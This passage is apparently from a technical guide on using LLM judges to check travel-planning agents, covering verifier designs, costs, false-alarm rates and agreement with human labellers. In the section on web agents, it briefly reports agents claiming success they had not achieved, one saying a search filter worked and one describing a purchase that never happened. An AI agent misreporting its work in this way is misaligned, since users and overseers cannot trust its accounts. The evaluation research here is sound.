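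A simple text classifier trained on labelled runs did much better. When both methods flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. Its AUROC also fell from about 0.83 on new tasks to 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or vice versa. A travel developer would need labelled runs from the same kind of agent.

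An itinerary can end with a confident claim such as "this plan gets you there in good time and within budget". A judge that must quote the arrival time and deadline before answering is less likely to accept this claim without checking it than a judge asked only whether the plan meets the request.

### Checking fewer steps at a time

A judge that has to approve actions before the agent carries them out may do better with fewer at a time. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested six judges on batches of one to eight planned actions, using pairs of plans that differed in one planted error. All six were best at telling good plans from bad with one or two actions. On retail tasks, the main judge's score (the share of bad plans rejected minus the share of good plans rejected) fell from 0.60 with two actions to 0.04 with eight, where it rejected nearly everything.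 But the judge also saw fewer tool responses with longer batches, because the agent had not yet made the calls. With those responses supplied, the score for eight actions rose to 0.49. Much of the drop therefore came from missing evidence, which is less of a concern for a judge that reads a finished run.

The only travel data on turn-level judges suggests that they raise too many false alarms, the opposite of the leniency that Fan and colleagues observed. In *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three LLMs to sort individual steps from TravelPlanner runs into five kinds of error or "no error". The LLMs matched the label on only 1% to 12% of steps. Depending on the agent, between 66% and 93% of the steps were labeled "no error", so the LLMs must have reported errors in a very large number of correct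 steps. A judge that always answered "no error" would have scored far higher.

This is weak evidence against turn-level checking, because the initial labels came from Gemma 3, one of the three LLMs tested as judges. The researchers then filtered and remapped the labels with a script and by hand, but the label check they report covers a different benchmark, not the travel steps. The judges may also have understood the categories differently. When the prompt included similar steps with their labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 4–9% to 56–80%. Developers may therefore get better results by including labelled examples of acceptable steps in the prompt, such as a flight search that the itinerary doesn't use.

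### Applying the results to travel

Faults show up in an agent's output more often than the refund desk results suggest. Mohammadi's method kept the original reply even when the agent had refunded too much, so the reply gave the wrong amount. In the real agent's runs, every reply about a refund stated the amount actually paid. An itinerary also repeats many of the times and prices that the tools returned, so a mistake will often change the itinerary.

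But a judge can't always recognise the change as a mistake, as with the believable price in fault B. Fault C might not change the itinerary at all, if the room costs the same on both nights. Any judge that reads only the request and the itinerary would then have a paired discrimination of zero, however capable the model. Other errors are obvious from the itinerary alone, such as the zero cost given for the journey from the hotel to the airport in a plan from Xu and colleagues' tests.

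The perfect scores for checking steps are the least likely to transfer to travel agents. The refund desk has a fixed procedure of six steps, while a travel agent may make more than twenty calls in many valid orders. Even at the refund desk, an extra rule that Mohammadi wrote to require the script's exact order of calls flagged 27 of the 47 real runs that the other rules had passed. The rule did catch all 50 cases where the agent failed to read the policy, and it raised no false alarms on the scripted runs. The refund desk also has no equivalent of fault A, where two correct responses together cause a late arrival.

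The table below applies the results to travel. "Measured" followed by a signed score means Mohammadi tested a similar fault at the refund desk, and the number is the 14B judge's paired discrimination. In these rows, the plan-only judge read the request and reply, the whole-trajectory judge read every step but was asked to assess the reply, and the turn-level judge was asked to check each step. The zeros assume that the fault leaves the itinerary unchanged. "Inferred" entries are based on what the judge reads and is asked, not on a direct test. *GroupTravelBench* uses code to check for the missing hotel night. The measured result for suitability comes from Qu and colleagues' comparison with travel specialists.

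| Travel fault | Plan-only judge | Whole-trajectory judge | Turn-level judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a search instead of making the one it needs | Measured: 0.00 | Measured: +0.12 | Measured: +1.00 |
| Searches for a hotel that does not exist | Measured: 0.00 | Measured: +0.64 | Measured: +1.00 |
| Skips a required check, such as an employee's hotel allowance | Measured: 0.00 | Measured: +1.00 | Measured: +1.00 |
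| Stops before the plan is finished | Measured: +0.78 | Measured: +0.94 | Measured: +0.88 |
| Makes a claim that no tool response supports (fault D) | Measured: +0.14 | Measured: +0.26 | Measured: +0.18 |
| Arrives too late because two correct times add up badly (fault A) | Inferred: can find it | Inferred: can find it | Inferred: misses it if each prompt contains one turn |
| Misstates a price (fault B) | Inferred: misses it unless the price is implausible | Inferred: can find it if the rubric asks for a comparison with tool responses | Inferred: finds it if the judge compares the response with the itinerary |
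| Searches for the wrong night (fault C) | Inferred: misses it | Inferred: may miss it if the rubric covers only the plan | Inferred: finds it if the judge inspects the dates in the call |
| Leaves a night without a hotel | Inferred: can find it | Inferred: can find it | Inferred: misses it, because no turn contains the gap |
| Does not suit the traveller's tastes | Measured: 54–60% agreement with experts when comparing two plans | Inferred: no better than plan-only | Inferred: misses it |

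## Combining the two checks, and what they cost

A judge that reads only the Wuhan request and itinerary can find fault A, the late arrival, while checks on single turns can find faults B and C. The verifier that Ning and colleagues built for DiDi's agent combines both approaches. It checks the plan first, then compares it with the tool responses, and turns the result into a reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains an agent to increase.

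### DiDi's two-stage verifier

Researchers from DiDi and the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology posted *DeepTravel* in 2025 and presented it at the KDD conference in 2026. Only the first version includes the verifier's prompts. The judge in both stages is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

In the first stage, the judge reads the request and the final itinerary and works through six questions. Is the answer complete? Did the agent understand the main requirement? Is the logic sound? Does the plan meet the other constraints, and any specific requirements? Is there a backup plan for emergencies? The judge explains its assessment and then picks one of six conclusions:

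- very satisfied
- very satisfied, but the plan ignores unexpected situations
- basically satisfied, but the plan misses other constraints or specific requirements
- dissatisfied, because the logic is unreasonable
- dissatisfied, because the agent misunderstood the main requirements
- dissatisfied, because the answer is incomplete

These ratings have to be converted to a pass or a fail, and the first version doesn't define the cutoff. The cutoff matters a lot for the Wuhan trip because, if the judge treats the 15:00 deadline as one of the "other constraints", a late arrival is rated "basically satisfied" and the plan may pass.

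A plan that fails gets a reward of 0 and the evaluation stops. For a plan that passes, the judge gets one prompt per tool turn, with the request, the itinerary and that turn's tool response. It answers two questions, whether the call's arguments and logic were right and whether the itinerary accurately reflects the response. The whole rule is a product:

r = G × T₁ × T₂ × … × Tₙ

G is 1 if the plan passes the gate, and each T is 1 if that turn passes. Otherwise they are 0, and the reward is 0 if G or any T is 0.

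### What the Wuhan run would score

With all four faults in place, the gate should reject the run because of fault A, so the turn checks never start. The reward is correct, but the log omits faults B and C.

Suppose the agent picks an earlier train and fault A disappears. The plan now looks fine on its own, so it passes the gate, but the check on turn 3 finds 520 yuan in the hotel response and 420 in the itinerary, and the reward is 0 again. The judge may still miss fault C. It has to assess the call's arguments, but the inputs listed in its prompt include the response and not the call, so it can notice the wrong night only if the hotel tool repeats the dates.

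If fault D is the only one left, the run would probably get a reward of 1. The gate has no tool responses to compare with the ten-minute walk. Each turn check has only one tool response, and most of the itinerary comes from other turns. A judge checking the hotel response has to ignore the train times because they aren't in that response, and it will tend to ignore the walk for the same reason. Even together, the two checks can therefore miss claims that no tool response supports, and claim tracing would have to catch them.

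### What each stage contributed

Ning and colleagues used a verifier with one stage missing to train versions of their smaller, 8-billion-parameter agent. Hard requests "with constraints" include a budget or personal preferences.

| Verifier used in training | Hard requests, no constraints | Hard requests, with constraints | Live users' requests | Passed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 20.24% | 21.40% | 49.75% | 70% |
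| Turn checks only | 18.24% | 20.75% | 26.52% | 66% |
| Plan check only | 5.25% | 10.76% | 32.45% | 58% |

The researchers conclude that the turn checks contribute more, especially on hard problems, and the first two columns support this. Of the 200 hard requests without constraints, the agent succeeds on about four fewer without the plan check, which could easily be chance, and about 30 fewer without the turn checks.

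But every percentage in the table except those in the last column comes from the same verifier that supplied the training reward. An agent trained without turn checks was therefore graded on checks it had never been rewarded for passing. The result shows that training with a plan check alone doesn't teach an agent to copy accurately, but it can't show that travellers would get better itineraries.

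The human ratings are the independent evidence, but they cover only 50 itineraries, so 70%, 66% and 58% are 35, 33 and 29 itineraries. If we treat the samples as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between 70% and 58% runs from about −7 to +31 points. The order agrees with the researchers' conclusion, but a different 50 itineraries might have reversed it.

In the column for live requests, by contrast, the plan check seems to matter more. But the 32.45% there also appears for a variant that skipped the initial supervised training, and an exact tie over 6,224 requests is unlikely. The 26.52% is also well below the 40.00% that the agent scored before any reinforcement learning, although people rated the agent with turn checks higher than that earlier one. A copying error seems possible, so it's safer not to draw conclusions from these two numbers.

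### How well the verifier agrees with people

The KDD version reports that the verifier and human annotators agreed 82% of the time, and raises this to 89% after allowing for human mistakes. The adjustment assumes that the verifier was right wherever the annotators were wrong. If the seven added points are the share of cases the annotators got wrong, the verifier's true accuracy could be much lower, because it may have agreed with some of those mistakes. If it agreed with all of them, its accuracy would be 82 − 7, or 75%. The developer would have to recheck the agreements as well as the disagreements to find where in this range the verifier's accuracy falls.

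DiDi's annotators mark seven criteria as true or false: whether the agent understood the request, whether the plan is complete, feasible, affordable and clear, whether it fits the user's habits, and whether it is free of fabricated facts. In the live evaluation, 82.58% of itineraries passed overall, but the pass rate on one of the criteria was only 76.62%. If an itinerary had to meet all seven, the overall rate couldn't exceed the lowest individual pass rate. Either the annotators used a looser rule for the overall verdict, or the two figures cover different itineraries. In both cases, 82.58% can't be read as the share of itineraries with no faults.

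People also pass more itineraries than the verifier does. In the first version, the verifier passed 62.77% of the larger DiDi agent's plans on live requests, while people passed 82% of their sample. For OpenAI's o1, the rates were 30.88% and 54%. The human rate is higher for 12 of the 13 agents. The real gap is probably wider, because the human sample also includes some synthetic requests, which the verifier generally passed less often. The annotators may have overlooked invented prices, or the verifier may reject many good plans, as one would expect when any of eight verdicts can trigger a rejection.

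### Counting the tokens

Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about four characters in English. We assume a run with seven tool turns of 1,500 tokens each and an itinerary of 1,000 tokens, and we ignore the instructions for now.

Scoring the whole trajectory in one call takes 7 × 1,500 + 1,000 = 11,500 tokens. Checking each of the seven turns in isolation takes 7 × (1,500 + 1,000) = 17,500, because every prompt repeats the itinerary. If each check also includes all earlier turns, so that the judge can tell whether a call made sense at the time, the total rises to 1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 7) + 7 × 1,000 = 49,000.

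A gate saves money only if it is cheap compared with the checks it avoids. Suppose 40% of plans pass. If the gate reads the full run, the average cost is 11,500 + 0.4 × 17,500 = 18,500 tokens, which is more than running the isolated checks on every plan. If it reads just the request and itinerary, about 1,200 tokens, the average is 8,200. In general, the gate pays for itself when

g < (1 − p) × t

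where g is the cost of the gate, p the share of plans that pass it, and t the cost of the turn checks. With these numbers, a gate that reads everything saves tokens only if fewer than 34% of plans pass. The short one does so up to 93%.

The saving shrinks as the agent improves, because more plans pass the gate. On live requests, 62.77% of the larger DiDi agent's plans passed both stages, so at least that share passed the gate. At the assumed sizes, this means an average of at least 12,200 tokens per run, about 50% more than in the example.

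Measured figures show the same pattern. *MCAIR* (2026), a study of how to detect unfaithful behaviour in agents, gave judges either the final answer or the full run. The average for GPT-4o-mini was 1,160 tokens per run with the final answer and 4,960 with the full run. Turns in that study were evidently shorter than the 1,500 tokens assumed here. Developers can get a better estimate by using averages from their own logs, because a hotel search that returns fifty rooms can be longer than the rest of the run.

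### From tokens to dollars

*GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price tracker, lists OpenAI's November prices for GPT-6.2 Sol as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists the same rates for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table uses these prices and assumes that the judge writes 200 tokens for each turn and 400 for the gate, and that 40% of plans pass.

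| Arrangement | Input tokens per run | Output tokens per run | Cost of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call reads the run and judges each turn | 11,500 | 1,400 | $37 |
| Seven isolated checks | 17,500 | 1,400 | $49 |
| Seven checks with all earlier turns | 49,000 | 1,400 | $112 |
| Gate reads everything, then isolated checks | 18,500 | 960 | $47 |
| Gate reads the plan, then isolated checks | 8,200 | 960 | $26 |
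| Gate reads the plan, then one call judges each turn | 5,800 | 960 | $21 |

The gate that reads everything now costs slightly less than the isolated checks, because skipping turn verdicts on rejected plans saves more on output than the extra reading adds. It is still a poor choice compared with the options in the last two rows.

DiDi's design uses isolated checks, but the option in the last row uses fewer tokens and lets the judge compare turns. Seven separate calls repeat the instructions seven times, so a 500-token rubric takes up 3,500 tokens instead of 500. The main argument for isolated checks is accuracy. In Fan and colleagues' tests, judges found the first faulty step less often in longer runs, so a developer whose trips involve twenty or more searches may want to split them.

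The table probably underestimates the output cost of a reasoning model, since providers generally charge for the reasoning too. If the judge wrote 1,000 tokens per turn, the output of the seven isolated checks would cost $70 per 1,000 runs, twice as much as their input. Switching to a cheaper model changes the total far more than any rearrangement of the checks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists the small model GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, one-twentieth of the rates above, so the $26 arrangement would cost $1.30. The developer would have to test whether Luna can detect the wrong night in fault C.

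Batching and caching can both reduce the cost. Anthropic halves its prices for batch jobs that can wait, and OpenAI also lists half-price rates. Caching lets a provider reuse text from the start of an earlier prompt. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, storing text costs $2.50 per million tokens and rereading it costs $0.20. If each of the seven checks begins with the itinerary and adds one more turn to the previous text, the provider stores 11,500 tokens once and rereads 37,500. The input cost for 1,000 runs then falls from $98 to about $36. The isolated checks save less, going from $35 to about $25, because they share only the itinerary. The checks can't all start at once, because a prompt can only reuse text that an earlier one has stored. The cheapest storage lasts five minutes.

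Caching also makes it cheaper to close the gap that DiDi's verifier leaves for fault D. For plans that pass the gate, a second call could read the same run and trace every claim in the itinerary. If this call also writes 1,400 tokens, the gate, turn verdicts and claim tracing together cost about $36 per 1,000 runs, or $30 with caching. That is no more than the cost of having one call judge the turns of every run without a gate.

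### One call against many

In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their single-call judge with AgentRx, which makes several calls per run. Their system, built at Huawei, shortens a run to at most 50,000 characters and has the judge find the faulty steps in one call. On 73 real failed runs of general assistants and retail agents, with GPT-5-mini as the judge in both systems, the single call cost about 0.6 cents per run and AgentRx about 3.4 cents.

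The cheaper method also located faults more accurately. In the retail runs where it reported a problem, it came within one step of 22 of the 28 faults that people had marked, while AgentRx did so for 14 of 27. This is encouraging for a developer who prefers a single call, but every run in the test had failed, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

Shortening the run is also riskier for travel than it appears from the results. The system uses coded rules to label each tool response as normal, a warning or an error, and cuts the normal ones first. All four responses in the Wuhan run are normal, so the 520 yuan price that exposes fault B would be among the first candidates for removal if the run needed cutting. The seven-turn run assumed above, at about 46,000 characters, would just fit within the limit. An average *GroupTravelBench* trip with turns of the same size would be nearly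 three times the limit.

### How long the traveller waits

A judge that checks a plan before the traveller sees it has to work faster than one that grades completed runs. DiDi's annotators mark an itinerary down for clarity if it takes more than 200 seconds to produce, and the agent's own searches use up part of that time.

A judge's running time depends mostly on how much it writes. In Mohammadi's refund desk test, the judge that read only the reply took in 578 tokens, wrote 132 and took 3.5 seconds per run on average. The step-checking judge took in 1,013 tokens, wrote 391 and took 10.4 seconds. Input rose by three-quarters, while output and time both roughly tripled. Asking for a verdict first and an explanation only for failures would save time but lose the benefit of having the judge reason before it decides.

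Isolated checks can run in parallel, which saves time. In *MCAIR*, a judge call took one to three seconds on average. At two seconds each, a gate followed by seven parallel checks would take about four seconds, while running all eight calls in sequence would take sixteen. Methods whose calls depend on each other are much slower. AgentRx averaged 147 seconds on the general tasks and 328 on the retail ones, so on retail the check alone would exceed DiDi's limit. Phan and colleagues' single call was more than eight times as fast.

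The developer also needs to decide how to handle judge calls that fail. Ning and colleagues report that their verifier sometimes broke down under the load of training, so they track its success rate. If a call times out, the system should retry it or set the run aside. If it recorded a 0 instead, the agent would lose its reward for a plan that the judge never checked.

### False alarms add up

Under DiDi's rule, false alarms build up over the turns as they do over the criteria of an all-or-nothing rubric. If each check wrongly fails 3% of good turns, and the errors are independent, seven checks all pass with a probability of 0.97⁷, or 0.81. The other 19% of good itineraries get a reward of 0. The number of turns matters as much as the error rate:

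| False alarms per check | 4 turns | 7 turns | 22 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 7% | 20% |
| 3% | 11% | 19% | 49% |
| 5% | 19% | 30% | 68% |

Over 22 turns, which is close to the average in *GroupTravelBench*, a judge that correctly passes 97% of good turns rejects about half of all good trips. Trips with more turns would look worse even if the agent planned them just as well.

The checks' errors may not be independent. If the errors all fell on the same few itineraries, perhaps those with unusual formatting, seven checks would reject as few as 3% of good plans. If no itinerary had more than one error, the checks would reject 21%. Real judges are probably somewhere in between, and the only way to find out is to run all the checks on itineraries that people have found to be correct.

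Some false alarms come from the prompt. DiDi's turn check allows three verdicts: satisfied, inconsistent with the tool response, or an error in the logic of the call. None of them fits a tool response that the itinerary doesn't use, so a strict judge could give the whole run a 0 because of one harmless flight search. Adding a "not used" verdict that counts as a pass would remove this problem.

Wrongful rejections are common in other fields too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In 10.7% of them, the checker had rejected a valid result. A further 4.7% involved broken tasks. The rate of wrong verdicts varied by benchmark. A business-software benchmark had none in 24 runs, while one that compared answers, page addresses and page contents with fixed expectations had 5 in 23. Most of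 these checkers were scripts, so the figures don't carry over to LLM judges.

These percentages are shares of the itineraries the judge rejects, whereas the 19% above is a share of the good itineraries. Suppose 400 of 1,000 itineraries are good and the judge rejects all 600 bad ones. Wrongly rejecting 19% of the good ones adds about 77 rejections, so 11% of all rejections are wrong. A developer who inspects only rejected itineraries would see the 11% and might not realise that the judge was rejecting about a fifth of the good ones.

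### Other ways to combine the verdicts

A developer can accept the false alarms, tolerate some failed checks, confirm each failure, or reject a plan only for serious faults. The comparison below uses the seven-turn run, a 3% false-alarm rate and a judge that finds 90% of real faults, again assuming independent errors.

| A plan is rejected if | Good plans rejected | Plans with one fault rejected |
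|---|---|---|
| Any check fails | 19% | 92% |
| Two or more checks fail | 2% | 15% |
| Any check fails and a second judge confirms it | 4% | 86% |
| A check fails on one of three essential turns | 9% | 91% if the fault is essential, 9% if not |

Averaging the verdicts and setting the pass mark at 80% gives the same result as the second row, because a plan with one failed turn still scores 6/7, or 86%. Wang and colleagues use this kind of partial credit when they score a desktop task by the share of subgoals the agent completed. It is a sensible way to compare agents, since completing nine subgoals out of ten is better than completing two. As an acceptance rule for trips, though, it lets six good turns offset a fatal mistake in the seventh. Weights help only if failing an essential turn is enough by itself to put the plan below the pass mark, which in effect turns the average back into a gate.

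For the third row, assume that the second judge confirms 95% of real faults and 20% of false alarms. This combination does best overall, and it's cheap because the second judge reads only turns that have already failed a check. By contrast, *AgentHER (2026)*, a method for turning failed agent runs into training data, had a second judge read every candidate, including those later rejected, and each accepted item cost 1.8 times as much. The 20% is an optimistic guess, however. A second judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the first will confirm them, which is one reason Mohammadi's majority vote produced no measurable gain at three times the cost. A different model with the full run in its prompt is more likely to disagree for good reasons.

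The last row depends on a list of serious faults that the developer writes in advance. For the Wuhan trip, it might look like this:

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The traveller misses the 15:00 deadline (fault A) | Reject |
| Nobody confirmed a room for 26 June at the alternative hotel (fault C) | Remove the hotel or search again |
| The price is 420 yuan instead of 520 (fault B) | Correct the price, and reject if the total now exceeds the budget |
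| No source for the walk to the river (fault D) | Look up the distance or delete the claim |
| The agent ran a search it didn't need | Record it and accept the plan |

This gives the traveller a usable plan more often than DiDi's rule, which scores faults B and C as 0, the same as a missed meeting. It also adds a decision that the judge can get wrong. If the judge has to rate how serious a fault is, it may rate a real one as minor, so it is safer to have the judge identify the type of fault and have code look up the consequence.

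Whichever rule the developer chooses, it's worth running every check on a random sample of runs, including those that fail the gate. Otherwise the fault counts are misleading. While fault A stops runs at the gate, the log contains few wrong prices. Once the developer fixes fault A, wrong prices will seem to increase even though the agent copies prices no worse than before.

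## Measuring how far the judge can be trusted

The last section's examples assumed a 3% false-alarm rate, but a developer has to measure the real rate on the agent's runs. Planting single faults in correct runs, as Mohammadi did, is an easy way to start, but the developer also needs to compare the judge's verdicts with people's verdicts on the agent's own runs.

### Labelling a sample of runs

The procedure has five steps:

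1. Draw runs at random from every agent in the comparison, including runs that the judge passed.
2. Have two people label each run independently, using the material the judge gets. Hide the judge's verdict, the other person's labels and the agent's name.
3. Measure how often the two people agree, then have them settle their differences. Keep the original labels.
4. Compare the judge with the settled labels. Report the share of good runs it rejects, the share of faulty runs it passes, and a measure of agreement that allows for chance.
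5. Repeat all this after any change to the judge model, the prompt or the agent.

In the second step, if people see more than the judge does, a disagreement may only mean that the judge lacked evidence. But if the judge reads just the request and the itinerary, people with the same material will also miss the 520 yuan price behind fault B. They would then agree closely with the judge, even though the traveller would pay 100 yuan more than expected. When the judge doesn't read the whole run, the developer therefore needs a second set of labels from people who do.

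A random sample may contain few rejected runs. The developer can label extra rejected runs, provided they weight the results afterwards. If a log has 900 passed runs and 100 rejected ones, and people label 50 of each, every labelled pass stands for 18 runs and every labelled rejection for two.

Suppose people label 100 itineraries and the comparison looks like this:

| | People: good | People: faulty | Total |
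|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The judge rejects 10% of the good itineraries and passes 20% of the faulty ones. It agrees with people on 84 of the 100, but some of that agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa removes this part:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated raters would agree if they passed 40% and 48% of runs. They would both pass 0.40 × 0.48 of the runs and both reject 0.60 × 0.52, for a total agreement of 0.504. The observed agreement is 0.84, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504), or 0.68.

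Kappa shouldn't replace the two error rates, because it also depends on how good the agent is. If 90 of the 100 itineraries were good and the judge made errors at the same rates, agreement would rise to 89% while kappa would fall to 0.53. A single agreement figure, such as the 82% for DiDi's verifier, is even harder to use because it doesn't show whether the judge is strict or lenient.

### Judges against people on web and phone tasks

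*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) was the first large test of LLM judges on web agents. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four agents, on tasks such as shopping and updating IT records. They recorded whether each run succeeded, had side effects or got stuck repeating actions. A second expert relabelled one agent's runs on one of the five benchmarks and agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

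None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, which is the share of passed runs that really succeeded. The most precise judge, built on GPT-4o, passed 83.1% of the successful runs, but three in ten of its passes were wrong. The benchmarks' own coded rules were more precise, at 83.8%, but passed only 55.9% of the successful runs, partly because some rules required an exact answer. For example, one rule required the name of a national park and rejected a full sentence containing it.

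Precision also depends on how many of the agent's itineraries are good. A judge that passes 90% of good itineraries and 20% of faulty ones has a precision of 86% if 57% of the itineraries are good, but only 53% if 20% are. A published precision may therefore not hold for a weaker agent.

The GPT-4o judge also overrated some agents more than others. These are the success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks:

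| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Coded rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge added 19 points to Qwen2.5-VL's score and 8 to GPT-4o's, which put the two models in the wrong order. The coded rules also reversed the order, but they did so by lowering GPT-4o's score more than Qwen2.5-VL's.

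Many of the judge's mistakes came from accepting the agent's account. In one run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy cereal, and the agent only put it in the basket, but the judge described a purchase. These mistakes are another reason to make the judge quote the tool responses.

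Later results are better. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs by four phone agents and had two to four people label each one. Pairs of labelers agreed on 88.4% of runs on average. The best judge matched the final labels on 90.9% of runs, and an adapted version of Lù and colleagues' judge matched them on 82.8% to 89.3%, depending on the model. Newer models probably explain part of the improvement, but the tasks and the main measure also differ.

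The best judge used a simple prompt with screenshots sampled from the run, and more elaborate methods didn't consistently beat it. Across all six methods, accuracy depended more on the method than on the model, but with the two weakest methods excluded, it depended more on the model. One method's accuracy was 80.1% with Qwen2.5-VL and 90.6% with GPT-5-mini. Wang, Gu and colleagues also examined the hardest cases for two of the models and found that one mostly rejected good runs while the other mostly passed bad ones. Switching models may therefore reverse the direction of the judge's errors even if the prompt stays the same.

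The study also tested which measure best predicts whether a judge will give agents the right success rates. Across 30 combinations of method and model, the best predictor was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good runs passed and the share of bad runs rejected. Precision, which Lù and colleagues chose as their main measure, was not a useful predictor. This is a good reason to report both how often a judge rejects good runs and how often it passes bad ones.

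### Four evaluators, one set of runs

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared four ways of scoring the same 2,160 tau2-bench conversations about flight bookings and retail orders. The conversations covered 90 tasks, each run three times with every combination of two agents and four arrangements of safeguards. The first evaluator was the benchmark's own comparison with the correct database and required actions. The second was a GPT-4.1-mini judge that read the transcript, and the third was the same judge with the company's policy added. The fourth was a coded rule that checked only whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change.

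The judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of conversations when it read them twice, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed. As with TravelBench's judge, whose repeated scores hardly varied, this consistency did not show that the verdicts were correct.

To find out which evaluator was right, two people labelled 120 conversations without seeing the evaluators' verdicts. They answered three questions separately: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. The table covers the first question and includes GPT-5.6 Sol, which judged the 120 labelled conversations without the policy. The error rates are recalculated from Im's figures as shares of the good or the bad conversations, weighted to represent all 2,160.

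| Evaluator | Bad conversations passed | Good conversations failed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 16% | 20% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge | 92% | 3% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge with policy | 88% | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge | 30% | 23% | 74% |
| Coded rule on database changes | 50% | 3% | 77% |

The small judge agreed with people barely more often than the 57% it would have reached by passing everything. It received shortened versions of long tool results and transcripts, but restoring the full text changed agreement by no more than two points, so missing text wasn't the main cause of the low agreement.

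Eleven of the labelled conversations contained a change that the agent should not have made, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's rules. The small judge passed all 11 and Sol passed six. With the policy added to its prompt, Sol caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered correct on every question. The addition turned a fairly balanced judge into one that rejected most good work, which is why the fifth step of the procedure includes changes to the prompt.

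The human labels show why kappa is worth reporting. On whether the agent was right to change the database, people agreed 75.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48. On policy, agreement was almost the same, at 74.2%, but kappa was only 0.31 because both people called most conversations compliant. None of the four original evaluators agreed with people on policy more often than a rule that labels every conversation "compliant" would. A travel developer who finds a kappa this low between two people should rewrite the criterion before concluding that the judge is at fault.

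The study is limited because one of its two labellers was the author and the other worked at the same organisation. The coded rule also requires specifying in advance whether each task calls for a change. An agent that books nothing makes no such change, so the nearest equivalent is probably the check in *Trip+* on whether the agent should have produced a plan at all.

### Known weaknesses and how to test for them

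*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists three weaknesses that a judge may have when it compares two runs. It may prefer the longer run, overlook a call to a nonexistent tool, or overlook a wrong argument in a tool call. The accompanying software tests for these by damaging a correct run in one of nine ways, such as repeating steps to make it longer, inserting a call to an invented tool, or altering an argument. It then checks whether the judge prefers the original.

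These tests have no results yet, because KC reports no judge's scores on agent runs. Its measurements cover one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, comparing written answers. The judge preferred an answer padded with repeated sentences in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones, but each language had only 40 such comparisons, so the difference is seven verdicts. Answer order was a bigger problem. In English, the judge gave the same verdict on only 63% of pairs when the two answers were swapped.

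Some evidence from real runs suggests that judges give too much credit for activity. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes an "effort bias", where judges reward completed tool calls that no longer matter because the user has changed the request. If a traveller switched from Wuhan to Changsha halfway through, a judge with this bias would still give credit for the Wuhan hotel search. Judges in that study also became less accurate as runs grew longer, especially when they had to choose between two full runs.

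The evidence on arguments is more detailed, and it shows that judges reject correct values as well as accept wrong ones. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on single arguments. In one case, an agent renting a car at Perth Airport used the correct vehicle number from an earlier search. The number appeared at character 2,946 of the 8,560-character search result, but the judge's input included only the first 1,000 characters. All four judges whose verdicts are shown for this example rejected the number.

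In a controlled version, the researchers put the correct value either near the start of a tool response or after the point where the response was cut off, while a wrong value stayed visible. They measured AUROC, here the probability that a judge scores a correct value above a wrong one. It was between 0.92 and nearly 1 when the correct value was visible, but fell to between 0.40 and 0.49, worse than guessing, when that value was hidden. A developer who shortens long hotel search results could therefore cause both false alarms and missed errors.

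Restoring the full text fixed this problem, but judges still tended to reject correct default values that the user hadn't mentioned, even when those values were in the tool's description. For example, a judge might reject a hotel search that leaves the number of rooms at one. Ma and colleagues had a separate model read the whole history, without seeing the agent's value, and write down what the value should be and why. With this note in the judge's prompt, AUROC in the controlled test rose to at least 0.98. For turn 4 of the Wuhan run, the note would read "26 to 27 June, because the traveller arrives on 26 June", and the judge would only have to compare dates.

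The note has to be right, though. When the researchers added extracts that happened to contain a wrong value, three of the four judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong arguments, while the largest accepted only two.

Another known weakness of LLM judges is scoring partly met criteria. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies which values agents favour when two conflict. Three psychologists scored 100 runs on 1,080 rubric items, giving 0 if the agent didn't meet an item, 1 if it partly did and 2 if it clearly did. The judge gave the same score as the psychologists on 91.8% of items. In the most common disagreement, the psychologists gave 1 and the judge gave 2.

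The psychologists were told to choose the lower score when the evidence was ambiguous, and a developer can add the same rule to the judge's prompt. Yes-or-no criteria that each check one thing also leave less room for partial credit.

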